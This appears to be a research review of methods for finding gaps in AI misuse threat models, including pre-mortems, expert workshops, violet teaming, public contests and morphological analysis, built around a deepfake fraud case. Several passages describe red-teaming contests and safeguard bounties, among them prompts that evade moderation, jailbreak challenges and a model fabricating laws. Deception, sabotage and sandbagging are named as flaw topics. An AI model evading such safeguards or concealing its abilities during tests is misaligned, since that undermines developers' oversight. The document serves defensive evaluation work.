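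A panel of senior faculty scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. A risk counted as good quality if it scored above 70 on both. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more good-quality risks and recommended better changes. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check which teams had identified the serious risks that the project had missed, and the pre-mortem teams did better on this too.

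This last measure makes the study much more informative than a count of reasons would, because the panel could compare the answers with real omissions. But the result comes from one scenario, and with four to six people per team, there were only about 17 to 25 teams. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the same comparison, reports in its abstract that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not superior in all of them.

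It is also unclear which part of the method helped. If the teams followed Klein's procedure, they wrote alone before talking, which may produce more ideas whether or not anyone has declared a failure. Gallop and colleagues credit the pre-mortem with overcoming "deliberate ignorance" and bringing out different perspectives. But the torpedo exercise is not a good test of Klein's argument about silence, which concerns people who have to keep working with the colleagues they criticise. Its teams were assembled at random for 45 minutes, and nobody's career depended on the plan.

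*Premortem light* (2016) provides some evidence about performance. Small teams of army cadets at Michigan Technological University completed six field challenges, using a short pre-mortem for half of them and their usual method for the rest. With the pre-mortem they made fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer overall. That report lists 48 cadets, and a later master's thesis lists 52. Measuring what teams did is a strength of the study. However, the cadets soon found out whether their plans worked, while people who write threat models may wait years to find out whether theirs work.

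The same thesis compared the pre-mortem with asking for the worst-case scenario. Among 72 people evaluating a plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In another experiment, with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so a team with another half hour might benefit from asking both questions.

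The largest record of pre-mortems in use comes from Savannah River. EFCOG collected data on 39 sessions there, each about three hours long, that identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. The project teams later reviewed their work activity by activity, using aids such as lists of risk topics. Of the 425 risks that ended up on the projects' registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems and the rest came from the later reviews.

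The 74% figure makes the pre-mortem look better than it was, because the pre-mortem came first and got credit for every risk that both methods would have found. The remaining 26%, which the later reviews found, is more informative. EFCOG reports that roughly the same share of risks were major in the later reviews as in the pre-mortems. Since that share was about 19% for the pre-mortems, they probably missed around 20 major risks. Nobody counted the risks that both methods missed. The people who used the method also wrote the report, and they had no comparison group.

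Experienced users outside the nuclear industry are enthusiastic too. In an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, a former leader of an external review team for the Pentagon recalls that in a couple of dozen reviews, a pre-mortem always taught the team something new. He doesn't say how much of this another method would also have found.

### Blaming outside causes

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) found a side effect of pre-mortems that matters for any developer examining its own work. Across three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined failing and gave reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined succeeding, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

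The people who imagined failure became less confident, as Klein would expect. But they were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. The exercise did not affect whether people acted to improve their results, for instance by doing more research.

Both effects were clearest in comparison with people who imagined success, so part of the difference in blame may come from the success group taking credit. The participants were also individuals thinking about their own performance. In a company session, sales staff and engineers may be willing to blame each other, which would bring out causes inside the company. At Savannah River, where teams did the exercise together, only about 6% of the pre-mortem risks were graded as force majeure, meaning events beyond anyone's control. This is mildly reassuring, although a team can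 blame a supplier or a regulator without the risk counting as force majeure.

At the voice-model company, the bias would lead participants to list brilliant criminals, a careless finance employee and a bank that failed to stop the transfers. All three explanations could be true, and the company could accept them without changing its threat model. Participants would be less likely to mention the reseller's exemption or the decision to rule out video meetings, because some of them were responsible for those choices.

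Banning outside causes would be a mistake, since a threat model is largely about outsiders and a missing criminal group is a real gap. It would be better to make people connect each cause to their own work. The leader could add two sentences to the prompt:

> The criminals had ordinary skills, and the victim followed its normal procedures. For each cause you give, name which line of our threat model or which of our decisions was wrong or missing.

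The first addition stops the team from blaming a brilliant criminal or a careless employee. It could also make the team miss a pathway that requires exceptional skill, so they should answer the original prompt first. The second addition requires anyone who blames the bank to point out that the threat model relied on banks to stop such transfers. Nobody has tested whether this wording reduces the bias. It also wouldn't make anyone act on the answers, so the threat model's owner should reply to each one in writing, as with a red cell.

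### No test on an AI threat model

No published work appears to have tested a pre-mortem on an AI threat model. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends pre-mortems for anticipating the worst outcomes of using AI, but does not report a trial of them.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran the closest experiment, reported in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026). In ten workshops, 54 people brainstormed the effects of a chatbot companion and a system for allocating kidneys. They used two structured methods other than the pre-mortem, one that traces consequences outwards in rings and one that describes what an affected person sees, thinks and feels. The experiment mainly tested whether AI assistance improved the results. The researchers also note that few studies have examined how structured brainstorming could help people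 assess AI's impacts.

The torpedo study would be a good model for a proper test. An evaluator could take a threat model written before some harm became public, give it to teams using different methods, and count how many found the pathway it left out. The participants would have to be unaware of the harm, which probably rules out the Arup fraud for anyone who works on voice cloning.

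## Asking people who know the target: practitioner workshops and tabletop exercises

A pre-mortem collects what a team already knows, but perhaps nobody at the voice-model company has ever worked in a finance department. The team then won't know which payment requests a clerk finds odd, which checks people skip when busy, or how soon anyone compares payments with the accounts. Fortune reported that in the Arup fraud, a week passed between the first contact with the employee and the start of the company's inquiries. An auditor might have expected such a delay, but nobody could learn about it by studying a voice model.

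Consulting practitioners can reveal pathways that a threat model misses because no one person knows enough to describe them. For example, a threat model might assume that staff would recognise a fake colleague in a live meeting. A speech researcher knows how good the imitation is, and a finance clerk knows how closely anyone examines a senior colleague who wants something urgently, but neither can judge the assumption alone. A scenario workshop combines such knowledge in a facilitated session where invited experts work through a described situation, often in assigned roles. The organiser invites people who run, defend or investigate the systems an attacker would use, along with people who know what the AI can do.

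### Searching for a pathway and rehearsing a response

The purpose of a typical cybersecurity tabletop exercise is to practise responding to an attack that the organisers have already chosen, not to find gaps in a threat model. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 such exercises, held between October 2024 and March 2026 for 743 trainees, most of them undergraduates. The trainees might play an incident response team that has to investigate a phishing email and report to managers. A web platform sends them "injects", such as emails, alerts or news reports, and moves the story forward when they reach a milestone.

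Trainees can discover during an exercise that the planned response doesn't work, but they can't discover the attack itself, because somebody has to write it and the milestones beforehand. Suppose a client of the voice-model company requires staff to call headquarters before any large transfer. A rehearsal might show that they skip the call when the executive on the screen is in a hurry. The voice-model company would then have one less reason to think the fraud unlikely.

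In a workshop meant to find attack pathways, the organisers describe a technology or a target, and the participants devise the attack. Tabletop exercises are weaker evidence that a developer's threat model is complete if the organisers knew the attack in advance.

Vykopal and colleagues also warn that when designers relied on their intuition, the exercises tended to cover topics that interested the designers rather than the gaps trainees faced. This warning applies to both kinds of exercise. They advise starting from incident reports and conversations with the people concerned.

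### Three early workshops and what happened later

In February 2017, Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a workshop in Oxford on how bad actors might use AI. It opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on neglected risks. Small groups discussed possible attacks and then possible defences. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists scenarios based largely on these discussions. One involves chatbots that win people's trust through long conversations and might eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat".

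The Arup fraud came close to this scenario almost seven years after the workshop. Arup confirmed fake voices and images, but not a chatbot that held the conversation by itself, as in the scenario. Still, anyone writing a threat model in 2023 could have found the faked video call in a well-known report.

University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop on AI and future crime in February 2019. The 31 delegates included 14 academics, ten people from government, police and defence, and seven from companies. The organisers had already collected possible crimes from research, news reports and even fiction. Groups of four to six rated these crimes, along with any they added themselves, for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. They placed notes on a grid with only a few spaces at each end, which made them pick out the extreme cases. From the average ratings the organisers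 calculated

severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit).

Taking the smaller of the two sums meant that a crime ranked high only if it seemed both likely to succeed and damaging.

Audio and video impersonation ranked highest. The organisers noted that people could already fake a scripted performance and that interactive fakes would probably follow, which was a good reason to doubt that staff would always notice a fake colleague in a meeting. But its profit score was the lowest of the four, partly because the delegates expected impersonators to find individuals easier to rob than institutions. That may be true in general, but the impersonators in the Arup case robbed an institution. A developer that followed the delegates' reasoning might have kept individuals in its threat model and dropped institutions.

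Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Innovation Lab at Europol, the European Union's police agency, held workshops with the agency's specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and other fields. The specialists tried out criminal uses on the chatbot. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists phishing messages that criminals can adapt for CEO fraud, in which they pose as a company executive. The specialists used GPT-3.5, and every use they identified also worked on GPT-4 in a later check.

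The Arup fraud was a CEO fraud that took place about ten months after Europol published the report. The match is again partial, because Europol's entry concerns written messages and Arup's statement does not establish that a language model wrote any of them. Europol's method had an advantage over the other two because its experts could see whether the AI helped with a step, while the delegates at UCL had to estimate this.

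These successes are encouraging but weak evidence, because a long list of possible crimes will probably contain something that happens. A better assessment would check every entry and count the serious harms that the lists left out. The UCL list, for example, has no category for AI-made sexual images of children, even though the delegates included people from the UK's National Crime Agency, which investigates child abuse. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of another university workshop, cites a study of 3,512 such images from a single dark-web forum, 90% of which were judged realistic enough to fall under the same law as real ones.

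### The violet-teaming workshop

The UCL delegates covered a wide range of crimes in two days, whereas each group in a more recent workshop followed a single imagined technology through its development, misuse and introduction by a government agency. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) calls this method violet teaming. It combines red teaming with blue teaming, in which defenders look for fixes, and considers how people and institutions would use the system. Titus and Russell proposed the idea in 2023, and Batalis and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to put it into practice.

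The subject was AI for biosurveillance, the monitoring of samples from people and the environment for signs of disease. The organisers chose a form that looks for anything that might cause disease rather than for a fixed list of known organisms. They divided the participants into groups of four or five with mixed expertise, each with a moderator from the organising committee who explained the scenario and took notes. The three linked sessions each had about an hour of discussion and a short debrief.

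In the first session, the groups played a committee advising the US Department of Defense on which AI capabilities would most improve biosurveillance. In the second, they played a well-resourced group that wanted to cause harm with a biological agent and had to decide whether to acquire the capability they had just proposed. In the third, they played government officials who had to introduce the capability while dealing with the misuse they had identified.

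The groups concluded that the AI capabilities they considered would be little help in designing a more dangerous pathogen, a common worry in discussions of AI and biology at the time. Adding them to a plan made it more complicated and less efficient than the alternatives. The groups were more concerned about attacks on the surveillance system itself, through its data or software, which could cause false alarms and undermine confidence in it.

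The role in the second session probably contributed to this result. Almost any answer is acceptable when an organiser asks how a technology could be misused, but a group deciding whether to acquire the technology has to compare it with what an attacker could do without it. The writer of a threat model has to make the same comparison.

One group had imagined an intruder making the system display a false laboratory result. Better computer security would make this harder but could not rule it out, so in the third session the group proposed that somebody telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. The Arup employee needed a similar rule. In another case, policy experts pointed out that a proposal required legal powers the agency in the scenario didn't have, and the group changed the proposal. This is the workshop's clearest example of practitioners supplying a fact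 that technical experts might have missed, although it concerned a remedy rather than a route to harm.

The organisers told participants about all three sessions at the start. They believe this made people more candid in the second session, because everyone knew there would be time to fix the problems they raised. Engineers who are proud of what they have built may find this format easier than a pre-mortem.

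Batalis and colleagues describe the misuse pathways as novel and non-obvious, but they are judging their own workshop. They had no comparison group, so the same experts might have produced the same ideas in an ordinary meeting. The general idea of corrupting an AI system's data was not new, since Brundage and colleagues had listed it in 2018. Its application to biosurveillance may have been new, but showing this would require checking it against a register of known pathways.

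The decision to play down pathogen design applies only to a few hypothetical capabilities that small groups discussed for about an hour, not to AI tools for biology in general. A threat model that dropped the pathway on this basis would rely on a new load-bearing assumption, which should have a signpost like any other.

### Design choices

An organiser repeating this has to decide whom to invite. Batalis and colleagues tried to include four kinds of expertise in every group. The last column of the table lists whom the voice-model company might have invited in 2023.

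| Kind of expertise | Biosurveillance workshop | Voice-model company |
|---|---|---|
| The field where people will use the AI | Researchers in biosurveillance | Dubbing studios and call centres that would buy synthetic speech |
| The technology | Computational biologists, virologists, and researchers who apply AI to biological data | Speech researchers and engineers who build meeting software |
| Daily operation and policy | Officials and contractors who run biosurveillance programmes | Payment clerks, auditors and bank staff |
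| Security | Analysts of AI security, biosecurity and terrorism | Fraud investigators and police officers who interview victims |

A technology company could easily fill a workshop with people from the second and fourth rows of the table, because it already employs such people or meets them at conferences. It would have to look for the clerks and auditors.

Discussions in mixed groups can be harder to keep focused. Some of the biosurveillance discussions wandered or stayed abstract because participants lacked enough shared background, and the organisers suggest an introductory session or better reading material. The opening talks at the Oxford workshop served this purpose.

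Organisers also have to decide how much of the scenario to fix. Detailed scenarios reduce arguments about what is possible and make groups easier to compare. When the organisers left details open in the misuse session, some groups spent time debating what to focus on. But Batalis and colleagues report that the most valuable and novel ideas came from these open discussions, when participants considered possibilities the organisers had not imagined. A sensible compromise when searching for gaps is to describe the AI's abilities and the target precisely but leave the attacker, the aim and the method open. Nobody appears to have tested this against a fully scripted scenario.

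Organizers also need to consider who plays which role. A payment clerk may play a criminal poorly, but she knows her own job well. At the voice-model company, a speech researcher could play the fraudster and describe each approach, and the clerk could explain how she would respond, which would provide evidence about the target rather than guesses about the attacker.

Good ideas can also get lost when someone writes up the results. The UCL organisers kept no systematic record of the discussions, so their account of the delegates' opinions relies on their own impressions. At Oxford, some participants thought that concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI, but the published report was limited to deliberate attacks by one party on another and mentions their view only in an appendix. That limit was reasonable for one publication, but a developer using the report as a checklist could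 easily miss concentration of power.

Batalis and colleagues recommend having a separate way to record ideas outside the session's task. Writing down every proposed pathway step by step would also help, because a description like "criminals could fake a meeting" is too vague to test. The notes should include the pathways a group rejected and its reasons, since one of those reasons may later turn out to be false.

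Participants should be able to correct the written record of a workshop. Brundage and colleagues sent their draft to all attendees and to other experts. They held the workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This makes it easier for a bank employee to admit that colleagues ignore a check. But later readers can't tell whether a claim about payments came from someone who works in banking, so the note-taker should record the speaker's expertise even when leaving out the name. Europol shared some material only with law enforcement, in a longer version of its report.

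### Familiar attacks

Critics of these workshops say that practitioners mostly describe attacks they have already seen. Europol's list gives this some support, because it consists mainly of existing crimes that a chatbot makes faster or easier, such as phishing, propaganda and simple malware. Europol also acknowledges that the information ChatGPT supplies was already freely available online. The least familiar item, a "dark LLM" that criminals run without safeguards, appears in the section on future developments.

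A particular threat model can still omit a familiar attack. Banks knew about CEO fraud long before anyone could buy a cloned voice, but an AI developer who had never heard of it could have learned about it in an hour with a fraud investigator. Experts also don't always repeat the standard fear. The biosurveillance groups examined it and set it aside.

The objection is stronger for harms without precedent. An organiser who asked the Hong Kong police in 2023 for past frauds that used a fake video meeting would have got none. A better approach would have been to ask what signs a company relies on to decide that a payment request is genuine, and then ask the AI researchers which of those signs AI could soon fake. The practitioner describes familiar checks, and the group finds the new pathway by working out how a new AI ability could defeat them.

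### The invitation list

The more serious problem is that organisers choose the experts. Someone who doesn't realise that payment clerks matter won't invite any, and the report won't show that they were missing. Of the 36 people on the Oxford attendance list, 11 belonged to one of the two institutes whose researchers chaired the workshop, and nobody was listed as working for a bank or a police force. Europol drew its experts from a single organisation. The UCL organisers chose the delegates and supplied most of the crimes for them to rate. They admit that current events, such as worries about election interference, influenced the ratings.

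The Oxford workshop's narrow guest list illustrates the problem, yet its report included the faked video call. The UCL workshop had police and finance professionals present but underestimated how profitable the crime could be against a company. AI researchers and security specialists can evidently find some pathways without help from people who work at the target. Practitioners may contribute more by judging whether the steps are realistic, for example whether a clerk would really pay. No published comparison shows how many extra pathways practitioners find.

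An organiser can overlook fewer experts by starting from the threat model instead of a list of contacts. For each step in the model, the organiser names a job whose holder carries out that step or sees it go wrong, then finds someone who does that job. Recent incident reports will suggest further jobs. Each person who accepts can also nominate somebody the organiser has never met, and the organiser can keep a few seats free for these nominees. The organiser still decides which steps and incidents to start from, but an open call to the public avoids that limit by letting people put themselves forward.

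## Asking the public: contests and bounties for misuse ideas

In an open call, the organiser publishes a question, offers a prize and lets anyone answer, so nobody has to know in advance who has the missing idea. Entrants also work separately, so they can't dismiss each other's suggestions the way the American officers did in 1940.

Aleksander Madry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, argued in *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023) that a few clever people in a room would never think of some dangers, which become visible only when the public starts using the models. When a listener objected that the company's safety advisory group consisted entirely of its own staff, Madry replied that people with similar experiences fall into groupthink and that his team planned to gather ideas from outside. If a company waits to learn from public use, the harm may come first. A contest might collect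 some of the same ideas earlier.

### Idea contests and safeguard bounties

An idea contest pays people to propose a harm pathway the organiser may have missed, while a safeguard bounty pays them to defeat a protection against a harm the organiser has already chosen. At the voice-model company, a bounty might reward someone who gets past the check that a customer has permission to clone a voice. An idea contest might reward someone who points out that resellers' customers never face this check.

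OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) is a safeguard bounty. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. It chose the questions in advance, so a winner could show that a safeguard had failed but could not add new dangers to the list.

Bounties can produce a very large amount of evidence. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, reported on a month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute in which entrants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. All the attempts aimed at 44 harmful behaviours that the organisers had specified, so a developer could fix every failure without making its threat model more complete.

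### OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge

The best-known idea contest for AI misuse is the Preparedness Challenge, which OpenAI launched in late 2023 at the same time as Madry's team. OpenAI told entrants to imagine that they were a malicious actor with unrestricted access to its models for transcribing and producing speech and for interpreting and generating images, and to "consider the most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse of the model". The misuse could belong to a category the company had already named or to a new one. OpenAI gave the example of an attacker using the models to trick workers at an infrastructure site into installing malware that shut down the power grid.

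The entry form had spaces for answers of up to 20 and 100 words, plus a link to a PDF of at most three pages. Entrants then had to imagine that they had joined the Preparedness team and write two more answers, of up to 300 and 150 words. OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for using its models through its API to each of up to ten entries. It promised to publish novel ideas and said it would look for recruits among the best entrants. The deadline was 31 December 2023.

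OpenAI later described the contest as part of its work on "unknown unknowns". Its policy for managing catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), acknowledges that its list of risk categories is "almost certainly not exhaustive" and makes the Preparedness team responsible for spotting new categories and arguing for their inclusion.

OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. It graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage and clarity. It reported that the ten best combined thoughtful ideas with proofs of concept and explained what AI added to an attack. This last requirement is good because it makes entrants compare the attack with and without AI, as the writer of a threat model does.

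OpenAI published the titles of nine winning entries. They concerned ransomware, prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in material that a model reads), a financial crisis in a strategically important country, finding private information, reverse-engineering classified information, obstructing access to medical care, choosing targets for blackmail and scams, using radio to interfere with flights, and tampering with patients' doses.

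Some of these subjects were familiar. Ransomware is an established crime, and cybersecurity was already one of OpenAI's four risk categories. The entries on medical care and financial crises look more promising, since neither subject had its own category. But the titles don't give the steps in each misuse pathway, so nobody outside the company can tell what was new.

Hundreds of people worked on their entries separately, but the main lesson OpenAI drew was that many of their ideas were the same. Roughly 70% of entrants emphasised that its models could make malicious actors more persuasive, for example in radicalising people or influencing politics. OpenAI may have prompted this answer, because the announcement that launched the contest listed individualised persuasion as its first category and gave an example that was also about deceiving people. However, many people in 2023 were worried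 about AI and politics anyway.

The repeated entries still had some value. If that many strangers can think of a pathway, criminals can too, so a developer should make sure it has a good test for that pathway.

### Whether any entry changed an evaluation

OpenAI said the contest had helped it find new types of risk and would improve its testing, but it did not name any test that had changed because of an entry. No published document appears to connect an entry to a later evaluation. The company said it was studying AI's effect on persuasion, but persuasion was on its list before the contest.

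Comparing OpenAI's policies before and after the contest doesn't reveal any influence either. The December 2023 framework tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and names five further areas for research, such as sandbagging and nuclear threats. None of the published winning subjects became a category, and persuasion, the entrants' favourite subject, is in neither of the 2025 lists.

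The list could have stayed the same for innocent reasons. Its categories are broad, so an entry about ransomware could have led to a new cybersecurity test without changing the list, and OpenAI might not have published the test. Under the 2025 policy, a tracked risk must also be capable of killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An entry about exposing private information could describe a real harm that falls well short of that threshold.

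The company's procedure may also have made it hard for an entry to have an effect. Under the 2023 framework, a new category needed a written case with the evidence for and against it. The case went to the safety advisory group and then to the company's leadership. An entrant could supply the idea, but a member of staff had to adopt it, write the case and submit it for review.

At DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, organisers of another contest asked people to find flaws in a language model called OLMo that were missing from its model card, the document describing what the model does well and badly. *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the winner's account. He noticed that the card did not mention legal advice, then asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, and it invented their contents.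 After judges told him he needed 20 different prompts to demonstrate the flaw, he wrote 12 more and won the prize for best single submission. His entry led the developers to add a warning to the card that the model might give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

The card gave entrants something specific to correct. A developer could do the same with a threat model by publishing the parts that are safe to publish and asking which lines are wrong or missing. It could then report what it did about each winning entry. Entrants would see what the developer already knew, but they might copy how it divides up the problem, as the mechanics did with their fault tree.

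### Undiscovered flaws and opposing arguments

OpenAI ran a larger contest in August 2025, this time for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone could download. The prize fund was $500,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a German research centre whose team did well, reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries.

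This contest falls between the two kinds. Entrants could choose the flaw, but OpenAI suggested nine topics, including deception, sabotage and data leaks. A flaw in a model is also only part of a harm pathway. For instance, an evaluator can't work out who would be harmed, or how, just from knowing that a model conceals its abilities during tests. MCML's team studied ways around the model's safeguards, which is close to what a bounty hunter does.

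OpenAI justified the contest by citing the value of "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles". Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the contest but objected that OpenAI asked for unknown vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew, and did not explain how it would act on what people found. Both criticisms also apply to the Preparedness Challenge.

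In 2023, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy held a contest asking the public for arguments, rather than attacks, that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winners, who received between $25,000 and $50,000 each. The announcement does not identify any view that Open Philanthropy changed as a result.

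Several winners argued against a reason for alarm. One put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' aims, below 1% by default. A misuse contest usually pays only for identifying more dangers, so nobody earns anything by showing that a listed pathway is unrealistic. Rewarding such arguments could save evaluators from testing for things that won't happen. It would also attract arguments for dismissing real pathways, so somebody would have to check the arguments carefully.

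Open Philanthropy's judges rewarded some entries whose conclusions they rejected, because a clearly stated argument is easier to answer. Schukraft also admitted that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners. The funder called a 2022 forecasting tournament the best recent challenge to its views. The tournament had not come through the contest, so the funder gave its organisers a separate prize of $75,000. An open call misses people who don't see it or decide not to enter, so an organiser should also search for work already published elsewhere.

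### Duplicates and machine-written entries

Open calls give judges a lot to read. ndurner, who entered the 2025 contest, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that it drew more than 600 submissions despite slim odds of winning. The rules allowed up to five findings per team, listed seven judges and set aside 16 days for judging. If every team had submitted five, each judge would have had to assess about 27 findings a day, unless other people screened them first.

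Language models make this problem worse because one person can now produce hundreds of plausible entries in an afternoon. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) examines contests with public scoreboards, in which a program scores each submission and anyone can build on the current best. It starts from the premises that one operator can easily pose as two solvers, and that paying only the winner rewards people who copy the leader and make a small improvement. In an idea contest, sealed entries make copying harder, but false identities are just as easy to create, and people, not a program, have to score the entries.

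Checking identities would limit repeat entries but could put off someone who wants to report a weakness at work anonymously. It may be easier to make the first stage very short. OpenAI's form already included a field for a 20-word answer, and an organiser could use answers of that length to group similar pathways before reading any PDFs. Judges would then read only the best few entries in each group, so a hundred machine-written versions of the same idea would take little of their time. However, a new pathway described in 20 words may look like an old one.

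### Prizes for vivid ideas

A prize can also attract the wrong ideas, because a dramatic story does well on damage and clarity, even though both are sensible criteria. The security writer Bruce Schneier mocked this weakness with a contest for implausible terrorist plots.

The scoring rules for the 2025 contest could favour a known flaw over a new one if judges simply added the scores. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), which survives in an unofficial copy, sets out scales from 0 to 10 for severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. A duplicate scores 0 for novelty and a substantially new pathway scores 5. A known flaw with catastrophic effects might get 10 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 2 = 22, while a new and serious one that is harder to reproduce might get 5 + 5 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 19. An organiser looking for gaps should therefore make novelty a condition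 of entry to the final round and use the other scores only to rank the remaining entries.

Requiring a proof of concept helps exclude far-fetched ideas, but it also favours ideas that today's models can already carry out. An entrant in 2023 would have struggled to demonstrate a live meeting full of imitated colleagues, yet the Arup employee joined one within weeks of the Preparedness Challenge's deadline. A contest meant to look further ahead could accept an argument that names the ability models still lack and explains how to test for it.

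### People who cannot or will not enter

Few members of the public can write a convincing technical entry. A payment clerk may know which check her colleagues skip but have no idea how to build a demonstration. API credits are also little use to her as a reward. They suit programmers, who were the people OpenAI hoped to recruit.

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, tried to reduce such barriers to entry. As *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes, they gave API credits to entrants who had no other funding and supplied notebooks for running the tests. After the first round, they sent entrants reviewers' comments and results from private models to help them improve their entries for the second. A misuse contest could also pair a clerk who has a good idea with an engineer who can test it.

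Language is another barrier. The DEF CON organisers began requiring entries in English partway through because the judges struggled to grade Japanese and Korean samples. The eventual winner's first successful entry had relied on switching between languages, so the rule probably excluded some real weaknesses.

Some experts cannot enter. A police officer or bank employee may be unable to disclose the cases that make an idea convincing, and a researcher at a rival developer may need an employer's permission. Confidentiality terms discourage others. Applicants to the 2026 bio bounty had to accept a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and message. This secrecy is understandable for biology, where collecting dangerous ideas is itself hazardous, but it will deter academics who need to publish, and it prevents other developers from learning from the findings.

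The Preparedness Challenge, by contrast, began by promising to publish novel entries. That might have deterred a bank employee who feared that a published entry would identify her employer. An organiser could let each entrant choose between public credit and a private report, and pay the same prize for either.

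## Listing every combination: morphological analysis

Many entries to OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge were similar, which suggests that a larger crowd doesn't help much if everyone starts from the same few ideas. Advocates of systematic listing would expect this, because they think searchers stop at the combinations they have seen before. The parts of the Arup fraud were all familiar in 2023 to people who worked on voice cloning, who knew that criminals impersonated executives and that companies held meetings by video.

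Morphological analysis means splitting a problem into dimensions, listing the values of each, and examining the combinations.

Suppose someone describes frauds on four dimensions with five values each, and looks for new ones by changing one value of a known fraud. This method reaches only 16 of the 624 other combinations. Another 96 differ from the known fraud in two values, and the remaining 512 differ in three or four. Most of the 512 may be nonsense, but this person can't know that without looking at them.

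### Zwicky's method and Ritchey's version

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist, developed morphological analysis at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s (Álvarez and Ritchey, *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, 2015). He used it to classify astronomical objects, develop jet and rocket engines, and think about the law of space travel, according to Tom Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis*. Ritchey, of the Swedish Morphological Society, has worked on a computer-aided version since the mid-1990s.

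Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains how a working group uses it. The group chooses the dimensions and lists the values of each. A combination takes one value from every dimension, so the number of combinations is

v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ,

where each v is the number of values in one dimension. Four dimensions of five values give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625.

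The group judges whether each pair of values from different dimensions could occur together, instead of reading all 625 combinations. Four dimensions can be paired in six ways, and each pairing contains 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so the group makes 150 judgements. Ruling out a pair removes every combination that contains it. The other two dimensions can each take five values, so that is 5 × 5 = 25 combinations.

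Checking pairs saves more work as the problem grows. Ritchey's 2022 overview, *General Morphological Analysis*, gives an example in which seven dimensions of six values produce 279,936 combinations but only 756 pairs. He reports that checking pairs can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations in a typical problem. At those rates, about 6 to 62 of the 625 combinations would remain. But he warns that it removes a much smaller share in models of the distant future, because it is hard to be confident that anything is impossible. Threat models for future AI systems probably have the same difficulty.

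Zwicky worked by hand and sorted pairs into possible and impossible. Ritchey adds a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched. He also distinguishes between pairs that are logically contradictory, pairs that are impossible in practice, and pairs that people reject as unwise or wrong. Threat modelers should not reject pairs for being unwise or wrong, because criminals won't avoid a combination on ethical grounds and may choose one that the analyst thinks inefficient.

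Practical impossibilities need more care, since many depend on current technology. Ritchey lets groups mark a pair as a "wild card" if emerging technology might make it possible. He also wants groups to write down the reason for each judgement immediately, unless it is obvious, because they will soon forget it. He says beginners tend to rule out too much because they look for a conflict between every two dimensions.

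### A table for voice fraud

In 2023, the voice-model company might have used these dimensions:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Person imitated | Executive; supplier; junior employee; relative; bank customer |
| Who or what the criminal deceives | Finance employee; IT help desk; private household; bank clerk; a bank's automated voice check |
| Channel | Email; text message; voicemail; telephone call; live video meeting |
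| What the criminal gains | A payment; new bank details on later invoices; a password; confidential documents; control of a bank account |

The team starts with the automated voice check that some banks use to identify customers who telephone. The check doesn't accept email, so the team rules out that pair, which removes 25 combinations. The check also holds no confidential documents, so the team rules out that pair too. This removes only 20 more, because five of the combinations with the second pair also contained the first and had already been removed.

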